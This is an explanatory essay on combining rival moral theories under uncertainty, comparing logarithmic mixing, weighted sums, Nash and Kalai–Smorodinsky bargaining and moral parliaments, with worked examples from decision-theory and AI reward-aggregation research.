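Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, and the logarithm of a positive score falls without limit as the score approaches zero. Log mixing therefore ranks any option that scores zero on even one candidate below every option that scores above zero on all of them, however little credence that one candidate has.

In practice, a very unlikely candidate has less influence than this suggests. Suppose the agent has 0.1% credence in one candidate and 99.9% in another. Cutting the unlikely candidate's score from 1 to one millionth lowers the mixed score by 0.001 × 13.8, or about 0.014. Cutting the likely candidate's score by 1.4% has the same effect. The unlikely candidate can block an option only when its score for that option is extremely close to zero.

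An unbounded utility function is a more serious problem, especially if its negative is also a candidate. To give a utility function u a positive gain on every option, the agent needs a zero point below all of u's values. To do the same for −u, she needs a number above all of them. Both exist only if u is bounded above and below.

Suppose a larger population is better according to one theory and worse according to the other. The agent could measure gains as the population N under the first theory and as M − N under the second, where M is some maximum population. If her credence in the first theory is p, log mixing then gives N = pM. With equal credence in the two theories, she aims for 5 billion people if M is 10 billion, and 10 billion if M is 20 billion. Neither theory determines M. If there is no largest possible population, she has to invent a limit, and the result depends on the limit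 she picks.

Another approach is to use the logarithm only above a threshold. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) transforms a score r with threshold τ into ln(r − τ + 1) above the threshold and β(r − τ) below it, where β sets the penalty for falling short. The researchers trained a small language model on the sum of a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward, transforming only the harmlessness reward, with τ = 0 and β = 2. An AI judge compared this model's answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the judge rated the first model's answers more harmless 75% of the time and more helpful 52% of the time. Removing the logarithm but keeping the steeper penalty made little difference, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the logarithm helps.

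The formula does work for u and −u even when u has no limits. With the same settings, and p as the credence in u, the total for positive u is

p ln(1 + u) − 2(1 − p)u

If p is between one third and two thirds, the agent stays at the threshold, u = 0. At 90% credence she chooses u = 3.5, and at 99% she chooses 48.5. She no longer needs an upper limit, but she does need a unit for u, because these numbers would represent different outcomes on another scale.

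### Averaging before or after taking logarithms

When an option is a lottery, the agent can take logarithms at two different stages. She can work out each theory's expected score and then take its logarithm:

p₁ ln E[U₁] + p₂ ln E[U₂]

Here E stands for the average over the lottery's outcomes. Alternatively, she can take the logarithms for each final outcome and then average:

E[p₁ ln U₁ + p₂ ln U₂]

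Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the first method, and they test it on James, who has a fixed philanthropic budget to spend on reducing poverty, on animal welfare, or on any mixture of the two. According to one of his theories, poverty relief does far more good per pound, and according to the other, animal welfare does. Every pound does as much good as the one before, so a weighted sum never favours splitting the budget. Yet Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that many people in James's position feel strongly inclined to split it.

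Suppose James has 70% credence in the theory that favours poverty relief. Log mixing recommends spending 70% of the budget on poverty and 30% on animals, which scores (0.7, 0.3). He could instead toss a weighted coin, giving poverty the whole budget with 70% probability and animals the whole budget otherwise. The expected scores are again (0.7, 0.3), so the total is −0.61 either way, and the rule ranks splitting the budget and tossing the coin equally.

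Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a budget would be just as happy with the coin. They think the weighted sum handles the case better. In their view, either James's theories don't score the options in proportion to the money, or splitting isn't better, even if it feels better. They also consider the defence that if many donors each tossed a coin, the total money would be divided in nearly the same way as if each had split their own budget. But they think this uses a rule for moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem between donors, and that the two should be kept apart.

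The rule also violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, shouldn't change which of the two is better. Suppose James gives his theories equal credence. Spending everything on poverty and spending everything on animals both have a weighted product of 0, so he is indifferent between them. Suppose each option is then mixed half and half with spending everything on poverty. The first mixture is still certain to fund poverty, and its product is still 0. The second is a fair coin toss between the causes, with a product of 0.5, so James now strictly prefers it, although he was indifferent between the original options.

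Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't treat this as an objection in itself, since any rule that genuinely differs from the weighted sum violates some axiom of expected utility theory. But it has an awkward consequence. If the coin lands on animals, spending everything on animals still has a product of 0, while another toss has a product of 0.5. Unless James commits himself to the first result, under this rule he should toss again every time.

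Taking logarithms of the final outcomes avoids this. The coin toss now has a total of minus infinity, because one theory always ends up with a score of 0, so James prefers to split the budget. The method has a different problem. Suppose his theories have equal credence and he can choose between these two options:

| | Expected score on each theory | Logarithm after averaging | Logarithm before averaging |
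|---|---|---|---|
| Certain outcome (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.69 | **−0.69** |
| Coin toss between (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) | 0.55 | **−0.60** | −1.15 |

The coin toss is better on both theories, but James rejects it if he takes logarithms before averaging. He would reject it even if the certain outcome were worth only 0.32 on each theory. So he would knowingly choose an option that, before the coin lands, is worse whichever theory is right.

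An agent has two ways to escape Harsanyi's theorem. Averaging before taking logarithms respects unanimity but violates expected utility theory, while taking logarithms first obeys expected utility theory but can override unanimity.

Another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows that the methods also differ on what counts as morally risky. It has two equally likely states and two equally likely theories. Act a scores 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second in one state, and the reverse in the other. Act b scores 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second in both states. The weighted sum is 1.5 for both acts. If the agent averages each theory's scores across the states before taking logarithms, act a is worth 1.5 on each theory and beats act b, which is worth 2 on one and 1 on the other. If she takes logarithms first, the acts tie, because each act scores 2 on one theory and 1 on the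 other in either state.

The same question arises when researchers train an AI system on the preferences of several groups. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) imagine that half of a population gives three alternatives rewards of 1, ½ and 0, while the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. Pooling everyone's comparisons produces a three-way tie, so a single reward model can't be used to identify the middle alternative as a compromise. They recommend learning the two rewards separately and then combining them, for example by maximising their product, which selects the middle. But if the system can randomise and the product uses expected rewards, a coin toss between the extremes ties with the middle. The middle wins outright only if the product is calculated for each final outcome before averaging.

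Averaging first seems easier to defend for someone who accepts her theories as stated. A theory's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function already specifies how good each lottery is, and taking logarithms first replaces that judgement with a more cautious one. If James still wants to split the budget, he may have some credence in a theory with diminishing returns, which he can add to his candidates.

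### Armstrong's defence of the weighted sum

Armstrong argues more generally for building caution into the candidates, to address the worry that a machine maximising a weighted sum will sacrifice something important. Minimum rules are a popular response to that worry because they protect whichever candidate is doing worst.

*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* describes a machine that can invest a budget of 1,000 in 1,005 variables, with diminishing returns. It knows that people care about five of them and about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. Some of the unknown variables are "stiff", meaning that raising them to a given level takes 40 times as much investment.

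If the machine maximises the average of the five known variables, it invests 200 in each and ignores the rest. Armstrong then has it maximise the expected average of all 105 variables that matter. It now invests in the unknown ones too, but gives them less priority because each has only a one in ten chance of mattering. The stiff variables stay barely above zero. This is still a bad result if human values are fragile, so that losing one important thing ruins the outcome.

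Armstrong therefore changes the candidates so that each scores an outcome by the lowest of the 105 variables that matter according to that candidate. The machine maximises the expected value of this minimum. When there are only a few stiff variables, it mostly neglects them, at the risk that one of them matters. When there are 40, the chance that at least one matters is about 99%, and the machine has to raise all 1,005 variables together. It is still maximising a weighted sum, but it behaves cautiously because the fragility of value is built into every candidate. Armstrong notes that the candidates could also use a smooth minimum, which would allow less conservative trade-offs.

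In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong generalises the argument. An agent who prefers a minimum or smooth minimum across candidates should have a reason to expect it to work better, and that reason must identify something that could go wrong with the weighted sum. She can then ask how bad this would be and how much she would give up to avoid it, and change the candidates accordingly. This gives her the same protection, which she can still weigh against other goals. Armstrong says he hasn't fully proved this.

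He also gives cases where the minimum rule does badly. Suppose there are a trillion trillion variables, and it is disastrous for one particular variable to fall below zero, but nobody knows which one. The minimum rule treats every variable as the crucial one, so none may go negative, whatever the benefit. The rule can also sacrifice a lot of value once one score is low. If the scores are 0.1 and 1, changing them to 0.101 and 0.102 counts as an improvement, even though it cuts the higher score by about 90% to raise the lower one by 1%.

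Armstrong's argument works well for taking logarithms before averaging, because the agent can replace each candidate U with ln U and use an ordinary weighted sum. Whether she should do this depends on what she is uncertain about. A machine that doesn't know how sharply human values curve may describe them better with ln U. But if a moral theory has a definite utility function, taking its logarithm changes the theory. The argument doesn't work for taking logarithms after averaging, because that rule can rank a coin toss above both of its outcomes, which no weighted sum can do.

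His variables also can improve in only one direction. Armstrong asks what the machine should do about a variable that people might want to be either high or low. Suppose one candidate's score is the lower of g and x, and the other's is the lower of g and 1 − x, where g is the level of everything else that matters. If g is 0.5, setting x to 0.5 gives both candidates their highest possible score, so a weighted sum is highest there at any credence between 0 and 100%. If g is 1, the candidates are exact opposites again, and a weighted sum is highest at whichever extreme of x is more likely to be right. Putting a minimum inside each candidate helps only if something else limits how much x can matter.

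Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, doubts that quantifying uncertainty is enough. A candidate's weight sets the rate at which the agent trades it against the others, not its share of the resources. If every candidate's scores run from 0 to 1, the right candidate is sure to score above 0 only if it has more than half the weight, because otherwise the others may gain enough to make up for its total loss. Demski accepts that plausible candidates usually overlap, which makes such a loss less likely, but he points out that strong optimisation tends to find unusual options on which they disagree. He mentions the weighted product as an alternative that never reduces a candidate to zero for the sake of the others.

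Demski also questions whether the right utility function will be on the list. The *AISC team report* accepts that maximising expected utility would be the best an agent could do with ideal beliefs, but argues that no agent will have them in practice. Prior probabilities are hard to specify, the calculations may be too large, and the actions that look best are often ones on which there is little data. Armstrong concedes part of this, suggesting that people may be bad at accounting for all their preferences, in which case a crude minimum could be safer in practice than a careful weighted sum.

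A reader of the 2021 post objected that an adversary might choose the unknown values. For example, suppose a driver can take either of two roads and an enemy has one landmine. A driver who thinks there is a 51% chance that the mine is on the left minimises the expected risk by always going right, but an enemy who can predict this will put the mine on the right. The driver does better by tossing a coin, which limits the risk to 50% wherever the mine is. To find this strategy, the driver has to consider the worst case, as a minimum rule does. Armstrong had already acknowledged that his model with 1,005 variables doesn't really deal with adversaries.

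This is a good objection when someone is exploiting the machine's rule. It is weaker for the donor, since nobody decides which moral theory is true in order to frustrate her. Demski's objection is harder for her to dismiss, because she can't be sure that her list of theories includes the right one.

### An experiment with molecules

In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) compared these formulas by training language models to improve potential drug molecules. Each task involved three to five properties, such as toxicity to the heart or the ability to enter the brain. The model had to improve the properties that fell short while keeping the others close to their original values. Gao and colleagues started with a model that succeeded on 33.7% of molecules, then trained it further by reinforcement learning, using different formulas to combine the properties.

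| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 33.7% |
| First algorithm, ordinary average | 24.2% |
| First algorithm, geometric average | 39.7% |
| Second algorithm, ordinary average | 9.5% |
| Second algorithm, smooth minimum | 37.3% |

Training on an ordinary average made the model worse than before. Gao and colleagues think it optimized the easy properties to the detriment of the others. Scaling all the properties from 0 to 1 raised the success rates further, to 48.9% with the geometric average and 47.0% with the smooth minimum. The second algorithm measures how far each molecule is above or below its group's average. Molecules below the average get negative numbers, which a smooth minimum can combine even though they have no logarithm.

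The comparison is a fair test of training methods, but its measure of success favours balance, because a molecule that fails on any one property doesn't count as a success. *GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate score for each of the two goals it combines. The goals are the user's welfare and the language model's own "welfare", scored on things like answer quality and length. Some models were trained on the sum of the two scores with equal weights, and others on their geometric average. On mathematics problems, the sum produced 0.29 for the user and 0.63 for the model, while the geometric average produced 0.42 and 0.61.

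The geometric average therefore led to a higher total, 1.03 compared with 0.92, even though the other model was trained to maximise that total. The same happened on the other three kinds of task. A model that perfectly maximised the total could never score lower on it, so at least part of the advantage came from the geometric average being easier to learn from. That is a good reason to use it in training, but it doesn't show that a morally uncertain agent should prefer balance for its own sake. The goals in both experiments were also partly compatible, since a molecule can be both safe for the heart and able to enter the brain, and a good answer raises both the user's score and the model's.

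## What would the candidates agree to if they bargained?

Log mixing requires a zero point for each candidate, which a utility function doesn't specify. Bargaining theory offers a way to choose one. In this approach, each candidate has an imaginary representative who cares only about that candidate's score, and the representatives have to agree on what the agent does. The zero point is the outcome if they fail to agree, which economists call the disagreement point.

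### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), asked which deal two people should expect to make when several would benefit them both. His solution is the deal with the highest product of their gains in utility. In his example, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, each on his own arbitrary scale, so the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a higher total but a product of only 56.

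He derived this rule from four conditions:

- Changing the unit of either person's utility function makes no difference.
- No available deal is better for both people than the one they choose.
- If the two people's situations are mirror images of each other, they gain equally.
- Taking away deals they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change their choice.

The proof starts by choosing units so that the deal with the highest product gives gains of (1, 1). No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1. All the deals therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side along the line where gains add up to 2. If every point in the square were available, the second and third conditions would require (1, 1). Removing the unavailable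 points leaves (1, 1), so by the last condition it is still the solution.

An agent with 90% credence in one theory and 10% in another doesn't want to treat them alike, so she has to drop the third condition. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes what remains without it.

 This 2023 paper, which is about cooperation between agents in distant parts of the universe, credits Ehud Kalai and Alvin Roth with showing that the other conditions, together with efficiency, allow any rule that raises each gain to a fixed positive power before multiplying. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the agent's credences as the powers. Among the options that give no candidate less than its disagreement score dᵢ, she maximises

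(U₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (U₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (Uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ

Taking its logarithm gives log mixing, with the disagreement point as zero and with each candidate's score averaged over a lottery first.

Nash's conditions don't require the powers to equal the credences, but there is a good reason to set them equal, which is that splitting a theory into identical copies then doesn't change the result. If the agent splits utilitarianism, with 60% credence, into two copies with 30% each, the copies contribute x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6, the same as the original theory. My Favourite Theory fails this test. If a candidate's power depends only on its credence and grows with it, the powers must be proportional to the credences to pass.

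Economists also support Nash's solution with models of how people haggle. In the best-known one, two people take turns making offers, with some risk at each step that the talks collapse. As that risk shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches Nash's solution. This is a reason to expect real negotiators to reach it. But moral theories don't make offers, so an agent who is uncertain between them has to rely on the conditions to justify the solution.

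### How the disagreement point decides between opposites

Suppose two exact opposites score x and 1 − x, with credence p in the candidate that scores x. If disagreement gives them a and b, and a + b is less than 1, the credence-weighted solution is

x = a + p(1 − a − b)

The amount in brackets is the surplus, the total that the two scores could gain from an agreement. Each candidate gets its disagreement score plus a share of the surplus equal to its credence. The result therefore depends heavily on a and b. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that no fact settles these values, because the bargaining is a metaphor and there is no answer to what would happen if it failed. They discuss several possibilities.

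One is the anti-utopia point, where each candidate gets its worst score among the available options. Here that point is (0, 0), so x = p, as with the random dictator.

Another possible disagreement point is the result of doing nothing. If that leaves x at 0.5, the disagreement scores already add up to 1 and there is no surplus. Nash considered only cases in which both people could gain. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) covers the other cases by defining the solution as the efficient outcome that is at least as good for each side as disagreement. For the opposites this is x = 0.5, whatever the credences, so even a candidate with 0.1% credence can veto any change that its opposite favours.

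The agent could also treat the random dictator as the disagreement point. The candidates' expected scores are then p and 1 − p, which again leaves no surplus. She can keep the lottery or set x = p, since each candidate's expected score is the same either way.

The mirrored pair √x and √(1 − x) behaves differently in this last case. With 90% credence in the candidate that favours a high x, the solutions are:

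| Disagreement point | Best x for exact opposites | Best x for the mirrored pair |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-utopia | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Doing nothing, with x at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random dictator | 0.9 | 0.97 |

A random dictator gives the mirrored pair expected scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Setting x to 0.97 instead raises both scores, to 0.99 and 0.16. But if x is already at 0.5, the mirrored pair can't agree on a change any more than the opposites can, because 0.5 is also on the mirrored pair's frontier, where any change that raises one score lowers the other.

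The random dictator isn't well defined if one theory has several favourite options and another theory ranks them differently. *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (2008) uses a similar disagreement point for two people, each with an equal chance of deciding, and restricts which of several equally good deals the winner may pick.

### Disagreement points in practice

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, use a random dictator, a lottery over which theory decides, for choices between separate options. In one of their cases, 10 giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. The agent can block either shaft, which saves every animal in it and drowns the rest, or block neither, which saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. She is evenly divided between a theory on which all the animals count equally and one on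 which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. If each giraffe counts as 1, tossing a coin to choose a shaft has an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither has a value of 18 on the first and 9 on the second, so the representatives of both theories would agree to it.

No such deal is possible in their version of the trolley problem. The agent can push George in front of a trolley to save two strangers, and has 10% credence in a theory on which she should. There are only two options, and the rival theories rank them in opposite orders, so bargaining doesn't change the random dictator's result, which is a 10% chance that she kills him. One of the paper's authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They also offer a variant in which the agent takes the option with the highest probability, so she leaves George alone.

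When the decision is how to spend money, one possible disagreement point (what happens if bargaining fails) is that each representative spends a share of the budget equal to the credence in their theory. Suppose Jane is evenly divided between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. Giving all her savings to a fertility charity scores 10 on the first theory and −10 on the second, and giving them to a contraception charity scores the reverse. Spending them on malaria nets scores 3 on both. If each representative spends half the money on their favourite charity, the effects cancel out and both scores are 0. Nets are better on both theories, and Nash's solution is to spend everything on them.

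Unequal credences make this compromise less complete. Kaczmarek and colleagues multiply the gains without weighting them, so credences affect the result only by setting each theory's share of the budget. If Jane has 60% credence in the theory that favours more births, disagreement scores 2 on that theory and −2 on the other. The solution then gives about 12% to the fertility charity and the rest to nets. At 70% credence, the fertility charity gets about 34%. A weighted sum of the same scores gives everything to nets until her credence reaches 65%, and then everything to the fertility charity.

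An option that nobody would choose can also change the result by moving the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who awards grants and is unsure whether the welfare of animals counts. He has four applications:

| Application | All species count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
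| Painful drug tests on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose his credences are equal. Without the rat tests, the anti-utopia point is (10, 0), and Nash's solution is to eradicate the disease. With them, the point is (−50, 0), and the solution is cash. Disagreement is now much worse for the theory on which animals count, which weakens its bargaining position. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking each theory's worst score from the Pareto frontier only, so that the rat tests make no difference.

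If disagreement is bad enough for the likelier candidate, even a very unlikely one can win completely. Suppose two opposites range from 0 to 1, and the likelier one has 99% credence. If disagreement scores −99 for the likelier candidate and 0 for the other, the formula gives the likelier candidate a score of x = −99 + 0.99 × 100 = 0, which is the unlikely candidate's favourite outcome. The example is extreme, but it shows that weighting candidates by credence doesn't guarantee that credence determines how much each one gets.

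### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Nash's condition about taking away unchosen deals is the most disputed of the four. A person who loses the chance of a very good deal might reasonably lower her expectations, even if she wasn't going to get that deal. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replace this condition with one about improvements in what is available, which leads to a different solution.

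Suppose the donor gives equal credence to her human-welfare and farm-suffering theories, measures gains from the anti-utopia point, and can divide her money to score 0.75 on both theories. She then learns of a new grant that scores 1 on the human-welfare theory and 0.7 on the farm-suffering theory. Whatever her score on the human-welfare theory, she can now do at least as well as before on the farm-suffering theory. Yet Nash's solution is now the new grant, so the farm-suffering score falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a lottery between the new grant and giving everything to hens, which scores about 0.77 on both theories.

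This solution is the point on the frontier where all candidates have equal scores, after each candidate's scores are rescaled so that disagreement is 0 and the best it could get is 1. With two candidates and the anti-utopia point as the disagreement point, that equal score is the highest level both can reach, so exact opposites get 0.5 each.

Credences have no effect on this solution, and the agent can't introduce them by counting a likelier theory several times. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives an example in which three players share a surplus and two of them have the same utility function. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half of the surplus to the shared function and half to the other player's. Nash's solution gives the shared function two thirds.

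The agent could instead require the rescaled gains to be in proportion to the credences. For exact opposites this gives x = p, the same as Nash's weighted solution from the anti-utopia point. But the rule fails when the candidates agree. Suppose one option is worth 1 to both candidates, the other is worth 0 to both, and she has 90% credence in one candidate. Every lottery between the options gives both candidates the same gain, so the gains can be in a ratio of nine to one only if both are zero, which means she has to choose the worse option. The unweighted solution avoids this, but it gives a candidate with 1% credence as much weight as one with 99%.

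### When there is a good third option

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider a third option worth (0.7, 0.7), alongside (1, 0) and (0, 1). With the anti-utopia point as the baseline, the credence-weighted solution is to choose the third option whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

A weighted sum of these scores gives the same answer over the same range and a different one outside it. At 90% credence in the first theory, the weighted sum selects (1, 0), while bargaining selects a lottery with a one in three chance of the third option and a two in three chance of (1, 0). The lottery's expected score is 0.9 on the first theory and 0.23 on the second. A random dictator would also give the first theory 0.9, but would give the second only 0.1. So under bargaining, the good third option raises the second theory's expected score even when the agent has only 10% credence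 in that theory.

A good compromise can also come from combining two decisions. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's cases, Jenny can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She has 50% credence in a utilitarian theory on which killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than helping the homeless. Her other theory is closer to common sense. On this theory, killing is much worse than letting two die, and helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk. The combined scores, with the utilitarian theory first, are:

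| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help the homeless | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny decides the issues separately, the theories rank her two options in opposite orders on each issue. Under bargaining from the anti-utopia point, she then tosses a coin for each, which gives both theories an expected score of 0. If she decides the issues together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories. Each theory loses on the issue that matters less to it. With these numbers, bargaining selects this combination as long as her credence in each theory is at least 5%.

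The bargain works because the theories disagree about which issue is more important. Under the utilitarian theory, 19 units are at stake in the donation and 1 in the killing, and under the common-sense theory the numbers are reversed. If one theory's values were the negative of the other's, every issue would have the same relative importance under both. With each concession, one side would then lose exactly as much as the other gained, relative to their scales, so combining decisions would achieve nothing.

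### The grouping problem

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat Jenny's case as an objection to bargaining, because her choice depends on how she groups her decisions. They call this the problem of small worlds. The least arbitrary grouping would include every choice she will ever make, but nobody can work out a plan that large, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary.

A weighted sum avoids the problem if the theories share a scale and agree that the issues are separate. With the scores in the table, Jenny's weighted sum favours letting the two die by 19 to 1 and reducing extinction risk by the same margin, and adding the issues together changes neither answer. But she loses this advantage if she normalises each decision separately, because both choices would then be ties. Kaczmarek and colleagues also note that a weighted sum with normalised scores has a small-worlds problem. The objection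 is therefore strongest when bargaining is compared with a weighted sum that uses a fixed scale for all decisions, which is also the version that needs the most information.

In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is worse than at least one version of the weighted sum. Besides the grouping problem, they objected that bargaining treats splitting a budget as no better than tossing a coin for all of it. In the version published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead find bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

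The main argument for bargaining is that it is less prone to swamping, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call fanaticism. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by a million doesn't affect Nash's solution if the disagreement point stays the same outcome. In their example, Heiyau is almost sure that insects can't suffer but knows that there are about 10¹⁹ of them. A weighted sum might tell her to spend nearly all her time and money on insects. Bargaining is less likely to, though it still could if the disagreement point is unfavourable. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are also unsure whether fanaticism is a mistake.

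Kaczmarek and colleagues have the best reply to the grouping problem. They propose that an agent's options are the plans she can decide on now. Nobody can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of her life, which rules out the largest grouping. Jenny can easily decide on any of her four combinations, so she should consider both issues together and choose the combination worth (9, 9).

This gives a principled answer when the decisions arrive together, but it is less convincing when they are a year apart. Suppose Jenny lets the two die this year as part of a plan to reduce extinction risk next year. Next year, she could treat the donation as a new decision with two options, and the bargaining solution would be to toss a coin. The utilitarian theory would then have conceded on the killing and might get nothing in return. To prevent this, she has to treat the earlier plan as binding, even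 though she could make a new one. The proposal also implies that two people with the same credences and choices can have different obligations if one is better at planning ahead. That may be acceptable, since a better planner has more options, but it remains unclear where one decision ends and the next begins.

### Threats

In his 1950 paper, Nash assumed that neither person could affect the other without consent. He dropped this assumption in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), which deals with threats. As Abreu and Pearce explain the model, each person first commits to a threat without knowing the other's. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the outcome is Nash's solution measured from that point. In the model, the threats therefore affect the deal without anyone carrying them out. Since the outcome is always on the Pareto frontier, a threat that improves it for one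 person makes it worse for the other. The choice of threats is therefore strictly competitive, even if both people have a lot to gain from a deal.

Suppose the donor has equal credence in her two theories, every pound does equal good, and each representative controls £500. If one spends it on nets and the other on hens, each theory scores 0.5. Now suppose the human-welfare representative threatens to spend £500 on a campaign for smaller cages, which would do nothing for human welfare and lower the farm-suffering score by 0.8. If the other £500 still goes to hens, failing to agree would score 0 on human welfare and −0.3 on farm suffering, and the agreed share for nets rises from 50% to 65%. The farm-suffering representative could respond with an equally harmful threat against human welfare. The agreed split would then return to 50:50, but failing to agree would be far worse on both theories,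 at −0.8 each.

This kind of extortion is impossible between exact opposites. The campaign for smaller cages works as a threat because it harms one side without benefiting the other. When two candidates are exact opposites over everything the agent can do, whatever harms one benefits the other, so a candidate that carries out a threat is pursuing its own goal. Threats that waste value are a problem only between candidates that agree about something, because both must prefer to avoid the waste.

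Armstrong sets extortion aside when a single agent is uncertain about her own utility function, because her only opponent is herself. This seems right about the agent, since she controls the whole £1,000 and has no reason to campaign for smaller cages, which her credences count against. Nash's model also assumes that people are committed to their threats, but Mao (1993) points out in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining* that making such a commitment is in principle voluntary. An agent who invents representatives for her theories also decides whether they can commit to threats.

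But threats can return through the model she uses. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online post that invites readers to develop a model in which delegates represent moral theories, asks what happens if the delegates blackmail each other or face prisoners' dilemmas. Jane's choice between fertility, contraception and malaria nets is a prisoner's dilemma if her representatives act separately. Each scores higher by funding its favourite charity than by buying nets, whatever the other does, yet both score higher if both buy nets than if both fund their favourites. Jane can solve this by choosing nets herself. But if she lets the representatives choose their own disagreement point, she gives them a reason to make threats, and the result will depend on which theory can make the more damaging threats.

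Fixing the disagreement point in advance removes that choice, but some fixed points have a similar effect. Abdullah's rat tests shifted the result towards the humans-only theory although nobody threatened to carry them out. Taking the worst scores from the Pareto frontier prevents this. Kaczmarek and colleagues' rule for money also excludes the campaign for smaller cages, because each representative must spend the money as their theory recommends, and the human-welfare theory doesn't recommend the campaign. The rule can't prevent the problem with Jane's theories about population, because one of them recommends funding contraception, which does as much damage according to the other as a deliberate threat would.

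## How do moral parliaments and divided budgets handle opposed views?

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, suggested a less formal bargaining approach ten years before Greaves and Cotton-Barratt applied Nash's mathematics to moral theories. He imagined a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain for each other's support and then vote, and the agent does whatever the parliament decides. Bostrom, who was working on the problem with Toby Ord, called the parliament a metaphor and thought it only roughly right.

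Under ordinary majority voting, delegates for a theory with 51% of the seats could ignore all the others. Bostrom therefore has the delegates falsely believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, when in fact the option with the most votes always wins. This belief gives a majority some reason to make deals, and the agent avoids the risk that a real lottery would pick an option hardly any delegates voted for.

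In Bostrom's example, someone has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. Her moral parliament mostly serves her own interests, but the utilitarian delegates can trade their influence on most issues for more influence on the one they care about most. She might therefore donate part of her income to research on human extinction and otherwise live selfishly.

### A hundred delegates and two opposites

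Suppose 60 delegates represent a candidate that scores x, and 40 represent its exact opposite, which scores 1 − x. If each side votes for its favourite, the delegates expect a 60% chance that x will be 1 and a 40% chance that it will be 0, so the larger side expects an average score of 0.6 and the smaller side 0.4. No deal can raise both scores, because they always add up to 1. Each side therefore votes for its favourite, the 60 delegates win with x = 1, and the less likely candidate scores 0. It would also score 0 with 499 delegates out of 1,000, as it would under a weighted sum.

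This assumes that the delegates make no deal when they are indifferent to one, but Bostrom doesn't say what they would do. If they all voted for x = 0.6, both sides would get exactly what they expect from the lottery. If either side were even slightly averse to risk, both would prefer a deal at some value of x near 0.6 to the lottery. A tiny change in one candidate's preferences could therefore move the outcome from 1 to about 0.6.

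Two sides with the mirrored values √x and √(1 − x) have much more to gain from a deal. The lottery is again worth 0.6 to one side and 0.4 to the other, but any x between 0.36 and 0.84 is better for both. Once they agree on an x in that range, all the delegates vote for it, and it wins whether or not the lottery is real.

### Giving minorities a real chance

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) begin with a real lottery, which they call proportional chances voting. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates can trade votes across motions, propose new options or agree to support a compromise. Each option then wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

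Newberry and Ord give two reasons for this rule. It prevents a majority from controlling every decision, and it gives large parties a reason to bargain even with small ones, since every vote for an option the large parties dislike makes that option more likely. They distinguish the rule from a random dictator because the parties bargain before they vote, so the winning vote may be for a compromise. But with exact opposites, there is no compromise that both sides prefer, so the result is the same as a random dictator's. In the example above, x is 1 with 60% probability and 0 with 40% probability.

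The drawback is that an option almost every delegate rejects can win. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest letting the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but then choosing the option with the most votes, as in Bostrom's version. Members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but an agent can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't.

They illustrate the parliament with Kira, who is choosing dinner and divides her credence among four views:

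| | Only human welfare counts (40%) | Vertebrates count too (30%) | All animals count (10%) | Eating pork is forbidden (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
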